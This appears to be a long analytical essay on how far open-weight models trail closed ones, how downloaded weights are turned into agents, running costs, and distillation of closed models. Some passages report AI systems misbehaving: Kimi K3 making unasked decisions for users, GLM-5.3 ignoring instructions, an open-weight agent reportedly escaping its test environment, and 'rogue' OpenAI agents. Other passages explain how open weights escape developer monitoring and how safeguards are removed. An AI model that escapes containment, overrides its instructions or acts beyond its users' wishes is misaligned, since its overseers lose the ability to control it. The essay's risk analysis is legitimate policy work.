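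UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate how many months Kimi K3 trails closed models, but their July 2026 results show a large gap in capability. In the 32-step network test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 flaws in a web browser's code, the best models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

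Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, and an attacker may need only one success. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one. Low prices would make it easier to keep trying. At the developers' advertised rates, AISI's longest runs cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a real network, though, failed attempts would probably alert somebody, whereas AISI's simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Average performance may therefore overstate the lag for attacks that people can retry unnoticed, but be about right when the first failure would expose the attacker.

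### Long tasks

An agent that pursues a goal for days must be able to complete long tasks, not only separate steps. The nonprofit METR measures this ability with time horizons. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of twelve hours completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person twelve hours.

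Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, fitted trend lines to METR's data using a simplified version of METR's method and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months. The closed models' time horizon had doubled every 5.5 months, so 4.4 months of progress multiplies it by 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. When the best closed model could manage twelve-hour tasks, the best open-weight model could therefore manage tasks of about seven hours.

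Mozilla also found that open-weight models' time horizon was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months. That date is uncertain because it comes from extrapolating two fitted lines, and a small error in either doubling time would move it a long way.

AISI's longer lag on simulated networks suggests that open-weight models trail closed ones by more on sustained work than on short tasks. One possible explanation is that small differences in accuracy compound over many steps. If one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 98%, then on a 100-step task where any error causes failure, the first succeeds about 37% of the time and the second about 13%.

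But this explains only a larger vertical gap. If the weaker model were exactly as reliable at each step as the best closed model of four months ago, it would do equally well on long tasks, and the horizontal gap would still be four months. A longer horizontal gap means that open-weight models are further behind in some other ability that long tasks require, such as recovering from mistakes or keeping track of a growing record of earlier work. This fits a test Mozilla cites, in which models had to find several facts scattered through about a million tokens (word fragments) of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%.

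The evidence for this is still limited. AISI treated its network results as weaker than those from the short tasks because it had only a few simulated networks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lacked persistence. The 4.4-month lag Mozilla reported on long software tasks is only slightly longer than Epoch's four-month average for general ability.

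### Public and private tests

Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by longer on tests that developers have not seen. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks put them eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. For each benchmark, the researchers divided the scores into levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the delay between the first closed model reaching each level and the first open-weight model reaching it. They collected about 110 of these delays.

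There are four different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails closed models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about two months behind, roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results, found a lag of eight months. AISI found a lag of five months on short hacking tasks and at least seven on simulated networks.

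GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern within a single subject, software engineering. CAISI tested it on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, and PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. GLM-5.2 was about 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test (75.3% against 81.0%) and about 36 points behind on the private one (41.7% against 78.0%).

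Developers may have trained on public test questions, or on many problems that closely resemble them. Epoch AI considers it plausible that open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, and says its four-month estimate may therefore be too short. PortBench is also harder, which gives better models more room to score higher than others. That difficulty could explain much of the difference in percentage points, but not a longer lag in months, because an older closed model would also have scored lower on PortBench.

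Another possible explanation is poor hosting. Testers often run Chinese companies' models through other hosting services to keep private questions away from those companies, and some of these services run the models badly. This would lower open-weight models' scores on private tests in particular. CAISI avoided the problem by running the weights on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce the developers' published scores on public tests. It still found large shortfalls on private tests, so poor hosting can't be the whole explanation.

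Developers' scores can also overstate a model's ability. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that all of Kimi K3's published scores came from its most expensive setting, which usually produces far more text per question than comparable tests of closed models do. He put Kimi K3 at least four months behind closed models, with a median guess of six, about twice the 95 days in Raschka's series. He also wrote that "the months are denser now," meaning that each month of lag contains more progress than it used to, so defenders could have a larger advantage in ability even if the lag in months shrinks.

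### Comparing models from different years

The measured lag can also depend on which generation of benchmarks a researcher uses. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against measuring all past models with one fixed set of tests, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era." A school mathematics test that separated good models from bad ones in 2023 barely distinguishes between models now. If researchers keep using it, open-weight models will seem to have caught up only because open and closed models both get nearly full marks.

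Epoch's index partly addresses this objection, because Epoch adds harder tests as the old ones stop being useful. But the index can't correct for a change in what people want from a model. It reduces ability to a single number, so a model that is excellent at exams and mediocre at long projects can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths, even though only the latter would make a good agent.

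This may be why researchers disagree about whether the lag is growing. AISI saw it shrink in hacking between 2025 and mid-2026. In the 17-benchmark comparison, it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and then grew on both private and public tests. Raschka's figures for the two Kimi models suggest it is shrinking. A forecast based on only one of these series would be unreliable.

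Even within a single year, the lag varies by ability. In September 2026 Epoch reported that open-weight models were about seven months behind at judging photographs of partly assembled furniture, a test of spatial reasoning. Mozilla found that Kimi K3 nearly matched OpenAI's best model on tasks in a computer terminal, scoring 88.3 to its 88.8, though most of the scores Mozilla collected came from the models' developers.

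### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these measurements count from a closed model's public release, but the developer had the model before then and may have others that it never releases. Edwards and Emberson note that closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, which makes the estimated gap too small. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. His series counts only publicly available closed models, so it presumably leaves out the restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

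If a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release, the true lag is seven months. The three months before release help only if the developer or defenders with early access use them for protective work.

Open-weight developers also have their models before release. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before it published the weights, and must have finished training it before that. If Moonshot is outside the services regime, it is the first outsider to have a model of that level. Public release dates therefore understate how long most outsiders wait, but can overstate how far behind the leading outsider is.

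### The range that matters for agents

The measurements differ enough in design that averaging them would be meaningless. Side by side, they look like this:

| Source | Test | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index, counted on release day | Four leading models, 2024–2026 | 2–4 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over levels of capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
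| Edwards and Emberson | ECI, averaged over days | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks, some private | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
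| Epoch AI | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | METR time horizons | Trend line | 4.4 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Public tests | Leading models | 4–6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Private tests | Leading models | 8–10 months |

A dangerous agent would have to work for a long time on problems that its developer had not prepared it for. Simulated networks, time horizons and private tests come closest to measuring that ability. On most of these measures, open-weight models trail by four to eight months, counted from the closed model's public release. Six or seven months is a reasonable single guess. The shortest lags in the table come from public benchmarks on the release days of the best open-weight models, conditions that make the lag look smallest.

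Outsiders with little money would wait longer for frontier capabilities, because the largest open-weight models need expensive servers. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from up to a year earlier.

Whether open-weight models trail closed ones by four months or eight makes a large difference to defenders. Commey's model assumes that defenders deploy their protection at a constant rate. If they take six months on average, the sequencing gap is zero, and open weights are the outsiders' fastest route, defenders would have about a 49% chance of finishing in time with a four-month lag and about a 74% chance with an eight-month lag.

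## From downloaded weights to a working agent

A well-funded outsider needs little extra time to turn downloaded weights into a working agent, because the developers of the leading open-weight models train them to act as agents before publishing them, and the other software an agent needs is free. This step therefore adds little to the lag that defenders can count on.

### The loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. To make it act, an outsider runs it inside a scaffold, which many developers call a harness, as does *Tide* (2026), a paper on hosting agents in data centers. A typical task runs like this:

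1. The user writes a goal, such as finding out why a program crashes and fixing it. The scaffold adds a list of tools, for example a web browser and a command line.
2. The scaffold sends the goal and the list to the model.
3. The model replies with some reasoning and a request to use a tool, perhaps to run the program.
4. The scaffold runs the command, usually in a sandbox, a virtual computer sealed off from the rest of the machine.
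5. The scaffold adds the result, such as an error message, to a record of the task.
6. The scaffold sends the longer record back to the model, which chooses its next step. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or a limit stops it.

The record is the agent's memory. The model keeps nothing between calls, so it loses whatever the scaffold leaves out of the record. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with its earlier reasoning always in its context, and warns that the model's output may become highly unstable if a scaffold fails to pass that reasoning back. On long tasks a scaffold can condense the older parts of the record, which doesn't seem to hurt performance much. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Kimi K3 scored 91.2 when the scaffold began condensing at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 when it kept everything.

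The same loop can run a bounded service or a rogue agent, depending on the goal that somebody writes in step 1 and the limit, if any, in step 6.

Scaffolds are also interchangeable. Moonshot's Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*, lists scores on the software engineering test DeepSWE of 67.5 in Moonshot's own scaffold and 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source one. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, the model did slightly better in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, than in Moonshot's. An outsider could therefore build a scaffold months ahead and swap in each new model on the day its weights are released.

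### Training a model to act

Most of the difficulty of building a working agent is in the model. A model trained only to predict text tends to lose track of long tasks or repeat commands that have already failed. Developers correct this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success.

*GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and Tsinghua University, explains how this works for agents. The developers first collect tasks that a computer can check, such as a software fault with tests that pass only after a correct repair. They built more than 10,000 of these from real software problems and command-line work, and added difficult web searches. The model attempts each task x several times, and attempt yᵢ receives a reward r(x, yᵢ). Training then compares each reward with the average r̄(x) over all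 attempts at that task:

advantage of attempt i = r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x)

If two of eight attempts succeed, and success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, the average is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. Training makes the model's choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. Training excludes the text the tools returned, since the model didn't write it. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the attempts don't change the model, so developers need tasks the model solves only some of the time.

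Agent tasks also vary greatly in length, and waiting for the slowest attempt leaves processors idle. Z.ai therefore generates attempts on one group of processors and trains on another, with over a thousand attempts running at once.

Much of this machinery is free to outsiders. Z.ai published GLM-5's code and weights, and its training software, slime, is also available. Moonshot released AgentEnv and two other parts of its training infrastructure with Kimi K3's weights, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Research notes titled *Kimi K3* list six engineering repositories in that release, all under permissive licenses, including the sandbox platform Moonshot used to train the model as an agent. Independent projects include *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, and the public sandboxes OpenSandbox and CubeSandbox,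 which *Sandman* (2026) cites in describing its own sandbox service.

Training data is the main thing missing from open releases. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. This makes it hard to reproduce such a model from scratch, but not to use it or train it further.

Few outsiders need to do any of this training themselves. In July 2025 *Kimi K2* (2025) described an open-weight model with a trillion parameters that Moonshot had trained on synthetic agent tasks and then by reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) added a method for splitting a task into parts and running an agent on each at the same time. GLM-5 followed in February 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot's model card compares Kimi K3 with two closed models and with GLM-5.2, an open-weight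 model released a month earlier:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (using many tools) | 76.5 | 77.9 | 74.9 | 59.9 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | – |
| GDPval-AA v2 (work from many occupations, Elo rating) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 1510 |
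| AA-Briefcase (long business projects, Elo rating) | 1548 | 1583 | 1495 | 1260 |

Moonshot ran many of the tests in Kimi K3's model card itself. On SWE-Marathon, Fable 5's safeguards redirected 35% of the tasks to a fallback model, which may have lowered Fable 5's score and inflated Kimi K3's lead. Even so, Kimi K3 scored more than three times as high on long software tasks as the open-weight model from the month before.

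Smaller developers can train agents too. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open model with 375 billion parameters. On Toolathlon-Verified, the model scored higher than four other open-weight models and nearly as high as two closed ones, though it did less well at web browsing.

Since mid-2025, open-weight developers have been training their models to act as agents before publishing them. If they published only models trained to answer single questions, outsiders would have to do the agent training, and the time this took would lengthen the period with AI services but no rogue agents.

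### Why developers build agents

Could developers be persuaded to leave that training out? The answer depends on whether customers want agents or only the services that agents provide.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, responds to the proposal that AI should only give advice, which people would then review and carry out. It argues that such "tool AIs" will lose to agents on cost, speed and even intelligence.

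The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, then speeding up everything else can never make the process more than 1/h times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for human approval can at most double its speed. The better the AI becomes, the more it is held back by waiting for people. People may also stop improving the results. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human players in chess contests between teams of people and computers were losing games through their own mistakes. He also argues that customers want results rather than advice. They want to reach a destination, and directions are a substitute for getting there.

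Gwern argues that agents have an advantage in intelligence because they can choose which data to look at, how long to think and which experiment to run next, while a tool works with what somebody gives it. An agent can also decline to act, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse than a tool. He concedes that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents, but he expects the pressure for it to remain.

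Drexler also thinks that buyers want results, and he treats agents as "a class of service-providing products." An agent that repairs software is worth buying for the repairs. He argues that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, and that people can guide and monitor fast AI research from outside its inner loop without slowing it down.

What people have built from open weights supports Gwern's claim that there is demand for systems that act. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the celebrated open-weight model of January 2025, for economically valuable work. In contrast, they judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualized revenue past $65 billion. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, also argues that laboratories make their models more agentic because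 users want it.

Gwern's point about learning is partly right. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text before it was trained as an agent, so most of its knowledge came from passive prediction. But Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn something complex from scratch and "the least bad way to learn how to control something complex." Developers now use it roughly for that second purpose.

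Drexler's account holds up better on what the agents are for. Kimi (2026), the announcement from Moonshot's model team, lists a chip design, an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events and a research report on the chip industry. Each job ends in a deliverable, and the customer still decides what to ask for. In the chip project, Kimi K3 worked alone for 48 hours using open-source design tools. If the work had taken 2,000 steps, a person spending one minute approving each would have added 33 hours. Drexler's kind of supervision, checking only the finished chip, would have added very little time.

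Drexler's argument doesn't apply well to customers who simply want more money, because they have a use for an agent with no particular job. Developers already measure progress toward such an agent. Vending-Bench 2 has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. GLM-5 finished with $4,432, the best result for an open-weight model at the time.

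The same published weights can be used to build services or agents, so which of them is right about the typical customer hardly matters for the services-only period. Low demand would reduce the number of people who build a dangerous agent, but one such person is enough to end the period.

### What a developer can no longer do

The developer of a closed model can intervene in the middle of an agent's task. Every pass through the loop sends the agent's record to the developer's servers, so the developer can read it and stop the agent by refusing the next call. If the developer retrains the model or adds a filter, every agent that uses the model changes at once.

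Moonshot's own comparisons include examples of these controls. Its in-house coding test has 80 tasks, some related to security. Claude Fable 5 sent 13 of the tasks to a fallback model and refused one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked ten.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the whole agent loop on their own machines, where the developer sees none of the agent's steps. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working. Users can also remove safeguards, though some models have few to remove. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with Z.ai, though the paper also said that defenders could benefit from the model.

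A license is a weak replacement for these powers. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes the terms of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta released in October. Users must accept a policy on permitted uses, display Meta's branding in their products and sign a separate agreement if their company earns more than $20 million a month. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Large companies will mostly comply because Meta can sue them, but the threat of a lawsuit gives a criminal group no reason to comply.

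Developers keep control for a short time if they sell access before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 for 11 days, and Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners. Many customers also pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model instead of downloading it. Cloutier and colleagues report that the host Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's interface handled at the end of March. A host can monitor and ban customers much as a closed developer can. But a banned customer can switch to another host or run the model on rented hardware, while a closed model is available only through suppliers its developer allows.

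### Hardware and cost

Running a model requires enough fast memory to hold its weights. N parameters stored at b bits each take N × b/8 bytes, so a trillion-parameter model needs 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits and 500 at 4 bits. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to use the compressed 4-bit format, and the table assumes 4 bits throughout. The B300 is an Nvidia data-center chip with 288 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | Hardware that could hold them |
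|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB | One gaming graphics card |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 188 GB | One B300 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 372 GB | Two B300s |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Two B300s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Six B300s |

Kimi K3 needs six chips rather than five because some of its data takes more than 4 bits. Willison (2026) gives the actual download size as 1.56 terabytes. The record of the task also takes up memory. These large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, 104 billion in Kimi K3's case. This saves computing but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

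One server with eight B300s could therefore hold Kimi K3, but Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficient use. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip per hour, a 48-hour job would cost $1,920 on eight chips and about $15,400 on 64. A single agent would leave most of that capacity idle, so the cost per agent falls sharply when many run together.

Paying Moonshot by the token is much cheaper for one agent. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with a speed of 32.9 tokens a second. A model writing nonstop for 48 hours at that speed would produce about 5.7 million tokens, costing about $85.

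Reading can cost more than writing because the scaffold resends the whole record at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 of them written by the model. Over 200 steps, the model writes 100,000 tokens but reads about 40 million. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million for text it has recently processed, so the job costs about $15, compared with about $120 at the full input price. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading, which is another reason to condense old records.

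An outsider who wants to avoid every provider's supervision has to pay for hardware instead. This is a small expense for a company or a government, but it may be prohibitive for a hobbyist, who would then have to wait until a smaller model can do the same work.

If Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate of a lag of up to a year still holds, a gaming computer would be able to run a model as capable as the best closed models of spring 2026 by about spring 2027. Mozilla's figures from September 2026 are a reason for some caution. The best model that fits on one server was ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor was 23 points below. Developers are working on small agents, though. Meta built the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer specifically for agentic use.

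### Agents that have run on open weights

Moonshot was one of the first heavy users of its own agent. Late in Kimi K3's development, an early version did most of the team's work optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. In another project, Kimi K3 took about two hours to reproduce astrophysics results that Moonshot estimates would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. The company chose these examples to advertise the model, so they show what it can do when it succeeds, but not how often it does.

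The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage cyberattacks, and the model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

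At least one open-weight agent also appears to have escaped its test environment. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired story from August, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent security researchers have disclosed agents that escaped from tests. The researchers' case involved Kimi K3.

The best-known use of an open-weight model in a real attack was defensive. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze the July 2026 intrusion. *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) and *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (China Economic Review, 2026) also covered this use.

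There is much less first-hand evidence of criminals running agents on open weights, but such use is also harder to detect. OpenAI and Anthropic could report on their agents because they had records of what the agents did. When somebody runs a downloaded model on private hardware, only that person has the record, and a victim may see an ordinary intrusion with no sign of whether a model was involved or which one.

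### What remains hard

Open-weight agents still make errors that a careful worker would not. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) had models build financial spreadsheets and reviewed the results in detail. Kimi K3 separated inputs from calculations and produced a working table of contents. But it typed fixed numbers into summary pages where formulas belonged, so the summaries would be wrong once an input changed. It also used assumptions without giving a source. The frontier agents in the comparison did not make these mistakes. Such mistakes are especially damaging in a long autonomous task, because the work looks finished and later steps build on it.

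Kimi models have also done worse in live competition than their benchmark scores suggest. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), models played the board game Risk against one another under time limits. Kimi performed about as well as GPT-4.1 and somewhat worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 10 to 13 months older than Kimi K2.6. That is a longer lag than almost any benchmark shows. This result comes from only one game, and the time limits penalize slowness as well as poor strategy, but a rogue agent facing active defenders would also be under time pressure.

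Moonshot warns of "excessive proactiveness" in its Kimi K3 model. Because its training emphasized long and difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and Moonshot advises customers to write explicit limits into the model's instructions. This is a defect for businesses, but it also means that an outsider needs little effort to get a model that acts without asking.

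Ordinary companies struggle more with running open models than with the models' ability. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, developers brought open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. About 27% named computing costs as a challenge and 23% named the difficulty of deployment, while 17% said the models weren't good enough. Moonshot released tools for running agents at scale alongside Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), and these should make deployment easier.

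Running many agents is harder than running one. At Moonshot's prices and speed, one copy of Kimi K3 writing continuously for a year would cost about $15,600, not counting charges for reading. A thousand copies would cost $15.6 million, which a government or a large criminal organization could afford but most other outsiders could not. Prices are falling, however. By Mozilla's count, the lowest price for access to a model of GPT-4's ability fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, or roughly a factor of three each year. If prices for Kimi K3's level of ability fell as quickly, the thousand copies would cost about $1.8 million a year by mid-2028.

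## Distillation: how selling a service spreads its abilities

A developer that keeps a model's weights secret but sells its answers is also selling training data, because outsiders can train their own models on those answers. This is called distillation. American developers and government agencies say Chinese companies did it on a very large scale in 2026. Nobody has measured how much distillation shortens the lag. A rough estimate is six to nine months, but the true figure could be much smaller if other kinds of training now matter more.

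### Training on another model's answers

Distilling a model that is available only through an interface takes four steps:

1. The outsider collects a large set of prompts, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example programs that fail their tests.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to make the remaining answers more likely.

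The last step works like ordinary training on text. Before a language model writes each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. Let x be the prompt, yₜ the token in position t of the teacher's answer, and p the student's probability. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimize the negative log-probability of the teacher's text:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the student assigns a 10% probability to the token the teacher wrote, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, using natural logarithms. Once training raises the probability to 80%, the token adds 0.22.

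When a developer distills its own model, the student can also see the teacher's full probabilities, q. The loss then covers every token v that the teacher might have written:

loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) log p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the teacher gives "car" a probability of 60%, "vehicle" 30% and "automobile" 10%. A student trained on the full probabilities learns about all three words from one example, while a student trained only on the text gets one of the words and needs many similar examples to learn about the others.

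A service can hide these probabilities, and most customers wouldn't miss them, but this only slows distillation. If the teacher picks its tokens at random according to q, the first loss averages out to the second over many answers, so the student can learn the same thing from more text.

### What a student picks up

In 2023 distillation looked like a poor way to catch up. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters judged the resulting models about as good as ChatGPT. But the models had copied ChatGPT's style more than its ability, and on tasks that the collected answers did not cover, they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

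Models that write out their reasoning made better teachers. In January 2025 DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1 along with several smaller models it had trained on R1's text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with four of these students, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
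|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student was within five points of its teacher on the easier mathematics but 22 points behind on science, which required more knowledge. Epoch AI notes that the "mini" models OpenAI distills from its larger ones also often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts.

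The student model most easily learns habits that recur in every example, such as how to format an answer, how to break a problem into steps, and when to call a tool. It learns facts only if they appear in the collected text and it is large enough to hold them. The text also covers only situations that the teacher got into, so the student has no example to follow after a mistake that the teacher would never have made. Developers therefore still need reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts.

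Distillation mostly doesn't copy a model's safeguards. Many are filters on the developer's own servers, and a company that wants useful training data has little reason to keep the teacher's refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports the company's own experiments, in which distilled models could help with dangerous work in biology and hacking even when the exchanges they were trained on contained little about either subject. Blocking dangerous questions would therefore not be enough to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

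### Disclosures and denials

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1 came out. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to hide it (Taipei Times, 2026). Google made similar complaints about Chinese companies that month, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic has published the most detail. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for another 28.8 million. Its September report accused seven Chinese companies and gave higher totals:

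| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
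| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |

The September report gives no totals for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models.

In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the same accusation more broadly in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and thought the Chinese government probably knew. Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, begun in July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of it to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted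 that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not answer the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, before its June story. That story, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder." Anthropic also accused SenseTime three months later. The Chinese embassy in Washington called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander," according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

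Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check the account records behind the accusations. But several developers and agencies describe the same practice, and independent researchers have found signs of it. Joachim Schaeffer, who helped study the leakage of hidden reasoning, told The Stack in *Stolen valor* that some open-weight models behaved in ways consistent with distillation, but that there was no proof. Large-scale distillation very probably happened, but it is less certain who ran any particular campaign.

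Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did something similar. Researchers who measured the lag by testing these models through the companies' own websites or interfaces may therefore sometimes have been testing Claude. This problem doesn't affect CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by eight months, because CAISI ran the published weights itself.

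### How much of the lag it explains

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said in 2026 that he knew of no good analysis of this question. The disclosures count exchanges, but as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, those counts don't show how large a part distillation plays in Chinese AI.

The three American agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Just Security quotes a weaker claim from Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, that distillation is part of the reason for China's rapid progress.

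Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train open models, thinks distillation is becoming less important. In *How distillation is used today*, he explains that developers mainly use a teacher's answers to start a student's fine-tuning, the training that follows general training on text. The answers help most when a developer moves into an unfamiliar field, such as research-level physics. Afterward the developer still has to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. He adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher.

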